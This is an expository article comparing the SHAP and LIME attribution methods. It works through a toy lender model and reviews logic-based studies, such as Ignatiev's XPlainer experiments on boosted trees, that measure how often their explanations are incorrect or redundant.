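# SHAP and LIME compared on the correctness and redundancy of their explanations

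## How SHAP and LIME work, and what correct and redundant mean

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each method returns an attribution, a list with one number per input feature that measures how much that feature contributed to the model's output. If a model rejects a loan application, the attribution might show that the applicant's debts counted heavily towards the rejection and that her salary counted slightly against it. Researchers at the University of Washington introduced LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and both are now widely used. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

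An explanation from SHAP or LIME is incorrect if the features it highlights are not enough to account for the prediction, and redundant if it includes features the prediction doesn't need. Researchers have been testing for these faults since 2019, and their results depend a good deal on how they define the two terms.

A model with three yes/no features, a, b and c, is enough to illustrate both the methods and the faults. It outputs 1 when a AND (b OR c) holds. It could represent a lender that approves anyone with a steady income (a) and either collateral (b) or a guarantor (c). The applicant here has all three, so the input is (1,1,1) and the output is 1. The model has only eight possible inputs, so readers can check every number below by hand.

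### LIME: a straight line near one input

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to any one input, even if it does nothing of the sort elsewhere. LIME fits that line and reports its slopes. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the model's insides, only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. It works in four steps:

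1. Perturb the input. LIME describes the input as a row of switches, one per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 replaces it. A switched-off word disappears from a text, a switched-off patch of an image turns grey, and a switched-off column in a table takes a reference value or a random draw. LIME makes many copies of the input, often thousands, with different switches off.
2. Query the model on every copy and record the outputs.
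3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that copies with many changes count for less.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the switches. Its coefficients are the attribution.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

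Here f is the model being explained, x the input, z a perturbed copy and z′ its row of switches. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from x. The sum measures how badly g approximates f near x. Ribeiro and colleagues call a good approximation "local fidelity", and it is the standard they set for LIME.

The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the original paper, it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Solving this exactly is intractable, so the algorithm first picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. Because the user chooses K, which limits the explanation's length, a short explanation is not evidence that the model relied on only a few features.

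Now the lender. Suppose that switching a feature off sets it to 0, that LIME tries all eight combinations, and that for the moment every combination counts equally. The best-fitting coefficient for each feature is then just the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For a that is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. For b it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and c gets the same. The fitted line is

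$$g=-0.25+0.75a+0.25b+0.25c$$

The linear approximation correctly gives 1 at (1,1,1), but it gives 0.5 at (1,0,0) and −0.25 at (0,0,0), where the model outputs 0. No linear function can reproduce an AND combined with an OR. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation when the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

With the proximity weights restored, D as the ordinary straight-line distance between rows of switches, and σ = 1, the scores become roughly 0.93, 0.20 and 0.20. As σ shrinks further, they approach 1, 0 and 0, because very close to (1,1,1) only the three single changes count, and of those only removing a flips the output. The scores differ because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, so none of them is a mistake, but someone has to choose the size.

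### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) computes its scores with a method from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players and divided among them the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already explained individual classifications this way, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

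Let N be the set of all M features, and let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when we add feature i to the features already in S. If we add the features one at a time in random order, the fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that the features added before i are exactly those in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected output from adding i, over all possible orders.

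Three features can arrive in six orders. Suppose that each unknown feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Before anything is known the lender's expected output is 0.375, since three of the eight inputs lead to approval. Learning that a = 1 lifts it to 0.75, while learning only that b = 1 lifts it to 0.5. Working through all the orders gives:

| Order of arrival | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
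|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| b, a, c | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| c, b, a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.458** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

The three values add up to 0.625, the output of 1 minus the starting point of 0.375. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they add two more. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three properties, and that LIME with its usual settings violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

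People often rely on this theorem, but it takes v as given. It determines how to divide credit among the features once someone has decided what "only the features in S are known" means, and there is more than one way to decide that.

### Filling in the absent features

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so finding the lender's output when only b is known requires values for a and c. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output over cases that share the known values. This is hard to estimate, so they approximate it by drawing the absent features independently of the known ones, usually from a set of real records called the background data. This approximation is the marginal version of v(S). An even cruder approximation, valid for linear models, sets each absent feature to its average.

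The conditional and marginal versions are sure to agree only when the features are independent of one another, and Sarpong and Commey regard this choice as the source of much of the disagreement between Shapley-based explanations. The lender shows how far apart they can drift. Suppose that in the lender's records everyone with a steady income also has collateral, and nobody else does, so that b always equals a. The model is the same and so is the applicant:

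| How the absent features get their values | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coin flips | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All set to 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Records where b = a, marginal version | 0.417 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Records where b = a, conditional version | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, b gets as much credit as a, because knowing b also tells you a. The guarantor, c, gets no credit, although the model uses it. The marginal version, in the row above, gets its numbers partly by running the model on people with an income and no collateral, who do not exist in these records. Both versions can be called SHAP, but the marginal one stays closer to the model's own formula and the other stays closer to the data.

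### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula uses every subset of the features, so 3 features require 8 subsets, 12 require 4,096 and 30 require more than a billion. Because this number grows so quickly, SHAP is a family of algorithms, two of which appear repeatedly in the experiments.

KernelSHAP works on any model. It is LIME's regression with different settings, and Lundberg and Lee introduce it as a combination of linear LIME and Shapley values. The penalty Ω goes, so there is no limit K and every feature can receive a score. The proximity weights give way to

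$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |z′| is the number of features switched on. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the fitted line through those two points exactly. For the lender each of the other six combinations gets a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083, the same as the table of arrival orders. With more features the weights become very uneven. With twelve, a combination that has a single feature on weighs about 0.083 and one that has six on weighs about 0.0003. LIME's weights only ever fall as more features go off. KernelSHAP's fall and then rise again, because a feature on its own is as informative about its contribution as a feature that is the only one missing.

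If KernelSHAP could query every combination, it would return exact Shapley values for the chosen way of filling in absent features. In practice it samples, as LIME does, so repeated runs on the same input differ a little. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation using a random forest with twelve input features on Adult, a set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. KernelSHAP used 1,500 sampled combinations and 40 background records, and LIME used 5,000 perturbed copies. Between two runs on an unchanged input, the median rank correlation of the feature ordering was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The two methods had unequal budgets, so this is not a fair comparison between them, but it does show that a LIME ranking can change when only the random seed changes.

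TreeSHAP is fast and exact, but it works only on decision trees and on models that add up many trees, such as random forests and boosted trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes how to use a tree's structure to handle absent features with little computation. The algorithm starts at the root. If a split uses a known feature, it follows the branch that the input takes. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training records that went down it.

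The lender's model is a decision tree that splits on a, then b, then c. To find v for the set {c}, the procedure averages over both branches at a. One branch ends at 0. The other leads to the split on b, where the procedure averages a leaf with value 1 and the result of the split on c. The known value of c leads to 1, so the average at b is 1. Averaging that with the 0 from the first branch gives 0.5, which is correct.

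Repeating this for each subset would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead sends all the subsets down the tree together and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each branch. For T trees with L leaves, depth D and M features, this reduces the running time from O(TL2^M) to O(TLD²). A model of 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features takes 0.08 seconds to explain. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get comparably steady values for its experiments on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features. Later algorithms such as *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduce the running time further, to O(TLD) in its case.

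TreeSHAP has two variants, which fill in absent features differently. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), the "path-dependent" variant uses the training counts stored in the tree to estimate the conditional version, but only imperfectly. The "interventional" variant, the software's default by 2023, uses background data to estimate the marginal version. When features are correlated, the two variants give different numbers for the same prediction.

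### Valid, minimal, redundant and incorrect

The strict definitions come from logic-based work on boosted trees, beginning with Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They apply to a set of features, not to a list of scores. Let F be the feature space, meaning every combination of values that the model could receive, and let f(x) now stand for the class that the model predicts. A set of features E is a valid explanation of the prediction for x if

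$$\forall z\in F:\quad\Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in E} z_i=x_i\Bigr)\;\rightarrow\; f(z)=f(x)$$

If the features in E keep their present values, the prediction stays the same however the other features change. The other terms follow from this definition.

- A **minimal** explanation is a valid set from which no feature can go without losing the guarantee. The papers call it an abductive explanation, or AXp.
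- A **redundant** explanation is valid but not minimal, so at least one feature can go.
- An **incorrect** explanation is not valid. Some input has the same values on those features and gets a different class, and that input is a counterexample.

The lender's applicant has all of them:

| Set of features | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | Redundant | b can go, or c can go (but not both) |
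| {a,b} | Minimal | Approval is certain whatever c is |
| {a,c} | Minimal | Approval is certain whatever b is |
| {b,c} | Incorrect | (0,1,1) gets a rejection |
| {a} | Incorrect | (1,0,0) gets a rejection |

One prediction can therefore have several minimal explanations, and neither of the two here is better than the other. Minimal explanations can also differ in size, so a minimal explanation isn't always the smallest one. On a larger model, one may have two features and another five.

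Ignatiev and colleagues called incorrect explanations "optimistic", redundant ones "pessimistic" and minimal ones "realistic". A year later, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, Ignatiev (2020) relabelled the same results as incorrect, redundant and correct. In those tables, "correct" means valid and minimal, so a redundant explanation is not counted as correct even though its guarantee holds.

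Checking a set of features takes one query to a logic solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exists. The solver searches for an input with the same values for these features but a different class. If it finds one, the set is incorrect. Otherwise, the procedure tries dropping features one at a time and repeats the query after each attempt. For {a,b,c}, it first tries dropping a, but the solver finds the counterexample (0,1,1), so a stays. It then tries b and finds no counterexample, so b is removed. Finally, it tries c and finds the counterexample (1,0,0), so c stays and the result is {a,c}. If it had tried c before b, the result would have been {a,b}.

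The solver needs the whole model written out as logical constraints, which is a much heavier requirement than LIME's or KernelSHAP's, but it is practical for tree models. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, give an example with three small trees trained on a simplified version of Adult. The model predicts an income under $50,000 when the trees' outputs add up to less than zero. If the person's education is fixed at a bachelor's degree and the working week at 40 hours or less, and everything else can vary, the highest total the trees can reach is 0.0770 − 0.0200 − 0.0580 = −0.0010. This is still below zero, so those two features form a valid explanation. The only other minimal explanation is education together with marital status. Combined, the two explanations have the same form as the lender's formula, education AND (hours OR status).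 SHAP and LIME both gave a non-zero score to a fourth feature, the person's family relationship, which appears in neither explanation.

### A demanding standard

Under this definition of validity, a set of features is correct only if every input that shares its fixed values gets the same decision. When a is fixed, three of the lender's four remaining inputs still lead to approval. When b and c are fixed, one of the two remaining inputs does. Both sets are therefore incorrect, and so is a set that holds in 999 cases out of 1,000.

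Neither method comes with such a guarantee. LIME is meant to imitate the model near one input, while SHAP computes an average, and the lender example shows what that average leaves out. With coin-flip filling, v(S) is the proportion of inputs agreeing with the applicant on S that lead to approval, so S is valid exactly when v(S) = 1. The Shapley value averages the changes in v over all the subsets, so nobody can tell from the scores which subsets had reached 1.

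Ignatiev concedes that local explanations are meant to be local, but doubts that they are much use to a person making a decision if they fail on other inputs. That seems right when the person takes an explanation as a rule ("with an income like this, approval follows") and so needs a guarantee that it holds for other inputs. It seems too harsh when the person only wants to know which feature weighed most.

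Another objection is that the feature space contains every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a husband recorded as unmarried. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) notes that this makes minimal explanations longer than necessary, and relaxes the condition to cover only inputs that satisfy known rules about the data. If the lender's records guarantee that b equals a, then (1,0,0) is excluded. {a} then changes from incorrect to minimal, and {a,b} from minimal to redundant, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

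### Two other meanings of the same words

In some experiments, "correct" instead means that an explanation agrees with a ground truth, which the experimenters know in advance because they built the data or the model themselves. One test in *Explainable AI for Trees* used real records from a US health survey but generated the outcomes from a formula containing only age and body mass index. Any credit given to another feature was therefore wrong, at least as a description of how the outcomes arose.

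The two senses can conflict. If the ground truth for the lender is the list of features in its formula, the right answer is {a,b,c}. But {a,b,c} fails the logical test because it is redundant, and {a,b}, which passes that test, appears to be missing c when compared with the formula.

In the health-survey test, a linear model trained on those outcomes could not fit the curved effect of body mass index, so it compensated by using other features related to body mass index. An attribution that reported those features would describe the model correctly, even though it would be wrong about the formula.

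"Redundant" can also describe data in which two columns carry the same information. Adult has a column for education and another that stores the same thing as a number, and Patel removed the second so that the credit would not be split between them. An explanation can be redundant without such duplicates. For example, {a,b,c} is redundant for the lender even when the three features are independent.

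### One attribution, three verdicts

SHAP and LIME return scores, and the logical test needs a set. Something has to turn the one into the other, and that something is the conversion rule. (Anchor, a method that many of the experiments include as a third competitor, returns an if-then rule instead of scores, so its output is already a set.)

For the lender, SHAP gives 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083, and the unweighted LIME fit gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The order is the same, with b and c tied. Here is what four reasonable conversion rules make of them:

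| Conversion rule | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every positive score | {a,b,c}: redundant | {a,b,c}: redundant |
| Keep the top two | {a,b} or {a,c}: minimal | {a,b} or {a,c}: minimal |
| Keep the top one | {a}: incorrect | {a}: incorrect |
| Keep every score above 0.1 | {a}: incorrect | {a,b,c}: redundant |

In the first three rows, the same attribution is redundant, minimal or incorrect depending on the rule, although the model, the applicant and the scores stay the same. In the last row, the rule makes the methods differ even though they rank the features identically. A fixed threshold is a poor way to compare them because their scores are in different units. In Patel's set-up, a SHAP score is a share of a change in probability, while a LIME score is a slope, the change in output per standard deviation of the feature. Rescaling each list of scores to add up to 1 does not fix this.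 SHAP then gives b and c about 0.13 each and LIME gives them 0.20 each, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate the methods in the same way.

The conversion rule also affects the results in a predictable way. Adding a feature to a valid set can never make it invalid, because the guarantee then has to hold for fewer inputs. Keeping more features from the same ranked list can therefore lower the share of incorrect explanations but never raise it, though it also increases redundancy. A result such as "60% of explanations are incorrect" means little unless readers know how many features the experimenters kept, so every experiment of this kind has to state its conversion rule.

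LIME needs a target length for its explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues note in a footnote that they used the size of a minimal explanation their own tool had already computed for the same input. In the lender example that size is two, and LIME's explanation would always be correct and not redundant. With a target of one it would always be incorrect, and with a target of three it would always be redundant.

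## Five datasets and boosted trees: the first count of incorrect and redundant explanations

In 2019 Ignatiev and colleagues ran the first large test of whether the features in a LIME explanation guarantee the prediction. They built a tool called XPlainer, which uses a logic solver to check explanations, and applied it to LIME and Anchor on more than 15,000 inputs. On four of the five datasets, most explanations from both methods were incorrect. A year later Ignatiev republished the results with figures for SHAP, which did about as badly.

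The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues trained one model on a random 80% of the records with XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. Each model had 50 trees per class, and each tree had a maximum depth of 3, meaning it checked at most three conditions before producing an output. Larger models were hardly any more accurate. The researchers then explained the model's prediction for every distinct record.

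| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Distinct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | 12 | 5,579 |
| lending | Whether a loan on the Lending Club website will turn out bad | 9 | 4,414 |
| recidivism | Whether someone released from a North Carolina prison will reoffend | 15 | 3,696 |
| compas | Whether a criminal defendant will reoffend | 11 | 778 |
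| german | Whether a person is a good or bad credit risk | 21 | 1,000 |

The paper that introduced Anchor had used the adult, lending and recidivism datasets to show Anchor's advantage over LIME. The other two came from research on algorithmic fairness.

### How XPlainer checks an explanation

XPlainer first rewrites the whole model as logical constraints. Every path through a tree becomes a rule of the form "if the answers are these, this tree contributes this number". The score of a class is the sum of its trees' contributions, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Let M stand for all these constraints, E for the features in the explanation, fixed at their present values, and π for the prediction. XPlainer then asks the solver for an input that satisfies

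$$E\wedge M\wedge\neg\pi$$

Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists the explanation is valid.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree asks a single question. Here are the scores, rounded, along with what they come to for a pit viper and a toad:

| Class | Question | If yes | If no | Pit viper | Toad |
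|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 | −0.055 | **0.008** |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 | **0.029** | −0.044 |

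The model correctly classifies the pit viper as a reptile and the toad as an amphibian. The explanation tested here came from Anchor, not SHAP or LIME. According to Anchor, the pit viper is a reptile because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. But the toad has none of these either, so the explanation is incorrect. The toad is a record in the dataset, so nobody can dismiss it as an impossible animal. Two of Anchor's four features, hair and teeth, aren't used in the model.

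When an explanation is incorrect, XPlainer tries to repair it. It starts with all of the animal's features, which together are always a valid explanation, and tries removing them one at a time, beginning with those outside the original explanation to preserve more of it. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. Only the milk and fins features come from Anchor's explanation. The repair isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible change, because finding that is computationally much harder.

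The repaired explanation leaves out venom, even though it is the only feature the reptile tree tests. With those six features fixed, every other class scores −0.054 or less, so reptile wins with −0.044 even without venom. Venom can also replace the tail, because a venomous animal scores 0.029 as a reptile, which beats the 0.008 that an amphibian can get for having no tail. The pit viper therefore has exactly two minimal explanations, which share five features and add either the tail or venom. The lender's approval likewise needed an income and either collateral or a guarantor.

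When an explanation is valid, XPlainer tries to drop features from it. For a bear, milk gives the mammal class a score of 0.311, and no other class can score more than 0.285, so milk alone guarantees the prediction. An explanation that listed milk and hair would be valid, but XPlainer would remove hair and count the explanation as redundant. If no feature can be removed, the explanation counts as correct, which in this experiment means both valid and minimal.

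Validating an explanation took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per input on average for four of the datasets, and 1.33 seconds for german. Finding the smallest valid explanation is harder, and took about a minute per input on german.

### What the count found

These are the figures that Ignatiev published for LIME and SHAP in 2020:

| Dataset | Incorrect: LIME | Incorrect: SHAP | Redundant: LIME | Redundant: SHAP | Correct: LIME | Correct: SHAP |
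|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 70.7% | 7.9% | 10.2% | 30.8% | 19.1% |
| lending | 24.0% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 80.5% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 85.9% | 4.6% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| compas | 71.9% | 60.4% | 20.6% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| german | 85.3% | 63.0% | 14.6% | 37.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

SHAP produces a smaller share of incorrect explanations than LIME on four of the five datasets, by 7 to 22 percentage points. LIME's share is smaller on the adult dataset, by 9 points. SHAP produces a larger share of redundant explanations than LIME on all five.

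Averaging the five percentages gives 67% incorrect explanations for LIME and 59% for SHAP, but this gives german, with 1,000 inputs, the same weight as adult, with 5,579. Counting every explanation equally gives 61% and 58%. The gap shrinks from eight points to three because SHAP's biggest lead is on german and its only loss is on the largest dataset. Neither average is the right one, since nobody chose these five datasets to represent the uses of SHAP and LIME. A lead that depends this much on the weights is weak support for recommending SHAP.

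The methods are even closer on the share of correct explanations. The unweighted averages are 23.1% for LIME and 23.5% for SHAP. When weighted by inputs, LIME is slightly ahead, at 33% to 32%. Most of SHAP's extra valid explanations were redundant, so they added little to its score on this stricter measure.

Correctness depends far more on the dataset than on the method. Both methods are correct at least three-quarters of the time on lending and almost never on german. The length of a minimal explanation probably accounts for much of this difference. On lending it averages 1.4 of the nine features, so a method often has to find only the one feature that determines the prediction. On recidivism it averages 6.0 of 15 features. There are 5,005 ways to choose six features from 15, and a single wrong choice can make the explanation incorrect.

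Anchor did worse than either method on four datasets, with 80.5% of its explanations incorrect on adult, 84.4% on compas and more than 99% on recidivism and german. On lending it did best, with 3.0% incorrect. The high error rates are a poor result for a method designed to return sufficient rules, though its rules were also very short. On german they averaged 2.2 features, while the smallest valid explanations averaged 6.3. No valid explanation there had fewer than three features, so any Anchor rule with one or two was bound to be incorrect.

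### Redundancy among the valid explanations

The redundant shares in the table are hard to compare directly. An incorrect explanation can't count as redundant, however many useless features it contains, because only valid explanations get as far as the refining step. A method that is rarely valid will therefore have few redundant explanations too. It makes more sense to ask what share of the valid explanations were redundant:

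| Dataset | LIME: redundant among valid | SHAP: redundant among valid | Average size of a minimal explanation | Average size of the smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 20% | 35% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| lending | 0.5% | 3% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 78% | 56% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| compas | 73% | 70% | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german | 99% | 100% | 9.0 | 6.3 |

(The percentages follow from Ignatiev's table. The sizes are those that Ignatiev and colleagues measured in 2019, when they repaired and refined Anchor's explanations.)

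SHAP no longer looks worse than LIME on every dataset. Its valid explanations are redundant much less often than LIME's on recidivism and about as often on compas. LIME still does better on adult and lending. On german, almost every valid explanation from either method contains something unnecessary, including all 370 of SHAP's.

These percentages have their own weakness because they cover different inputs for each method. On the recidivism dataset, about 220 of LIME's explanations were valid, compared with about 520 of SHAP's, and those 220 may be unusual cases. A better comparison would use only the inputs for which both methods gave a valid explanation, but it can't be made from the published totals.

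### The trouble with length

LIME had an advantage in this experiment because its target length was the size of a minimal explanation that XPlainer had already found for the same input. Ordinary LIME users have no way of knowing that size.

This also limits how redundant LIME's explanations can be. Suppose XPlainer finds a minimal explanation with five features, so LIME returns five. If LIME's set is valid but redundant, dropping one or more features leaves a valid explanation with four or fewer, so XPlainer's explanation wasn't the smallest available. If LIME had always been given the smallest possible size, none of its explanations could have been redundant.

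The last two columns of the table fit this reasoning. On lending, XPlainer's minimal explanations are about as small as possible, and LIME's explanations are almost never redundant. On german, XPlainer's minimal explanations are nearly three features longer than necessary, and LIME's valid explanations are redundant 99% of the time. LIME's redundancy figures therefore depend heavily on how close XPlainer's explanations are to the smallest possible size, and they are a poor guide to how redundant LIME's explanations would be if a user chose their length.

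Readers can't tell from the published work how long SHAP's explanations were. The 2019 paper has no SHAP results. Ignatiev's 2020 table includes them, but the text around it refers back to the 2019 experiment and gives no rule for converting SHAP's scores into a set of features. It also doesn't name the SHAP algorithm or the background data. Marques-Silva's 2020 lecture slides, *Machine Learning Meets Automated Reasoning*, repeat the table without adding a rule.

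XPlainer later became XReason, and Ignatiev explains in *XReason*, the documentation for the tool's code, that a user-supplied setting determines the size of LIME's explanations. The same setting can limit SHAP's explanations, but by default it does not. If the 2020 experiment used the default, SHAP could return more features than LIME. Longer explanations tend to be incorrect less often and redundant more often, which may be why SHAP's explanations differed from LIME's in both these ways on four of the five datasets.

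Adult is the exception, because SHAP has more incorrect and more redundant explanations there. Length could be part of the reason here too. LIME's number of features was fitted to each person, whereas a general rule for cutting SHAP's scores could keep too few features for one person and too many for the next. SHAP may also rank this model's features less well for this purpose. Running both methods with the same number of features on each input would help separate these two possible causes, and XReason already has a setting for this.

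Retraining the models could also change the numbers. Each dataset had only one model, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. Ignatiev warns that the exact figures are unlikely to be reproducible because training involves randomness, but expects the published scripts to give similar ones.

### How far the explanations miss

A verdict of "incorrect" gives no idea of how often an explanation fails. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, a companion study from 2019, measured the size of the failure. They used a measure called precision:

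$$\text{precision}(E)=\frac{\text{number of inputs that match }E\text{ and get the predicted class}}{\text{number of inputs that match }E}$$

A valid explanation has a precision of 1. In the lender example, income alone has a precision of 0.75, and collateral with a guarantor has 0.5.

There are far too many inputs to try one by one, so Narodytska and colleagues used a program that estimates how many solutions a set of logical constraints has. They tested rules from Anchor whose precision Anchor itself had estimated at about 0.99. The models were small binarized neural networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1.

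| Dataset | Anchor's estimate | Over all inputs | Over inputs at most 50% different from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The rules were therefore much less reliable than Anchor estimated, though a typical rule on adult gave the right class about two-thirds of the time even over all inputs. The rules did better near the original input, as expected from a method that looks for local explanations, but on adult and recidivism they still failed there about one time in five.

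These numbers can't be assumed to hold for SHAP and LIME. In the 2020 lecture slides, Marques-Silva mentions in passing that those methods gave similar results, but the slides contain no figures for them. Precision scores for SHAP and LIME on the boosted trees would be very useful, because the 61% of LIME explanations that were incorrect on adult could be nearly correct or completely wrong.

### Later tests

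Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the five-dataset comparison of SHAP and LIME since 2024. Researchers who work on explanations with formal guarantees have mostly tested Anchor alone or stopped including model-agnostic methods. When Ignatiev and his co-authors returned to boosted trees in a 2022 paper, a reviewer asked for a comparison with a model-agnostic method, and they chose Anchor. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) covers 20 datasets but excludes LIME, SHAP and Anchor because they offer no formal guarantees.

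The closest later test on the same data is *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025). It uses Anchor to explain XGBoost and three other kinds of model on adult, lending and recidivism, and looks for rules that contradict each other. Two rules conflict if they predict different classes and some input satisfies both. At least one of them must then be incorrect, so this test catches some of the same failures without checking each rule separately. It found conflicts for every dataset and every kind of model. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) checks directly whether Anchor's explanations of neural networks are sufficient, and finds that they are sufficient less often than the explanations from networks trained to explain themselves. Both results suggest that Anchor's problems weren't limited to the 2019 models, but they don't help decide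 between SHAP and LIME.

Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026) returned to XGBoost in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, using a model that predicts sudden cardiac death from 20 features. The data came from 120 patients with heart damage from Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. They report that logic-based explanations were faithful to the model in every case, and more consistent and robust than those of the heuristic methods they compared. The perfect faithfulness score is expected, because logic-based methods guarantee faithfulness by construction. They also note that the public version of XReason depends on an old version of XGBoost, which makes the original experiment harder to repeat.

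The logical tools can also have faults. The *Release Notes* for PyXAI, a different package for guaranteed explanations, list fixes for bugs that a 2025 paper had found in the package's explainers. An error in translating a model into constraints could make an invalid explanation look valid. Rejecting a valid explanation by mistake is easier to catch, because every incorrect verdict comes with a counterexample that anyone can feed to the original model. Ignatiev points out that when solvers find no counterexample, they can also produce a proof that another program can check. The proof would still depend on the translation being correct.

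### Does an attribution claim to be sufficient?

A defender of SHAP or LIME could object to the whole experiment, because the features that either method scores highest aren't meant to guarantee the prediction. The experimenters used the scores to choose a set of features, treated that set as a guarantee, and marked it incorrect when the guarantee failed.

The test applies more directly to Anchor, because its rules are supposed to be sufficient, at least with high probability. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly treats anchors and SHAP explanations as different concepts, describing an anchor as an outline of a whole region in which the model behaves alike.

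Ignatiev and colleagues didn't run SHAP on the animal model, but the model is simple enough to work out the result by hand. Suppose SHAP explains the model's reptile score for the pit viper and fills in absent features independently of the known ones. That score depends only on whether the animal is venomous, so SHAP gives all the credit to the venomous feature and none to the others.

SHAP's explanation accounts exactly for the reptile score, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction. For example, a stingray is also venomous, and its fins give the fish class a score of 0.195, well above the reptile score of 0.029. The valid explanation that XPlainer found has no features in common with SHAP's. Neither contains an error, because SHAP explains why the reptile score is as high as it is, while XPlainer explains why no other class can exceed it.

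Ignatiev and colleagues would reply that people use explanations to understand why a model behaves as it does, so the explanations need to reflect real properties of the model. An explanation that applies equally well to an input with a different prediction does not seem to do that. Chagas and colleagues make this complaint about LIME and Anchor. The problem is serious in medicine, where a doctor who reads that certain test results account for a patient's low risk may assume that the next patient with those results is also at low risk. Ignatiev adds that if a model misbehaves and its explanation then turns out to be incorrect, the user may trust the model even less.

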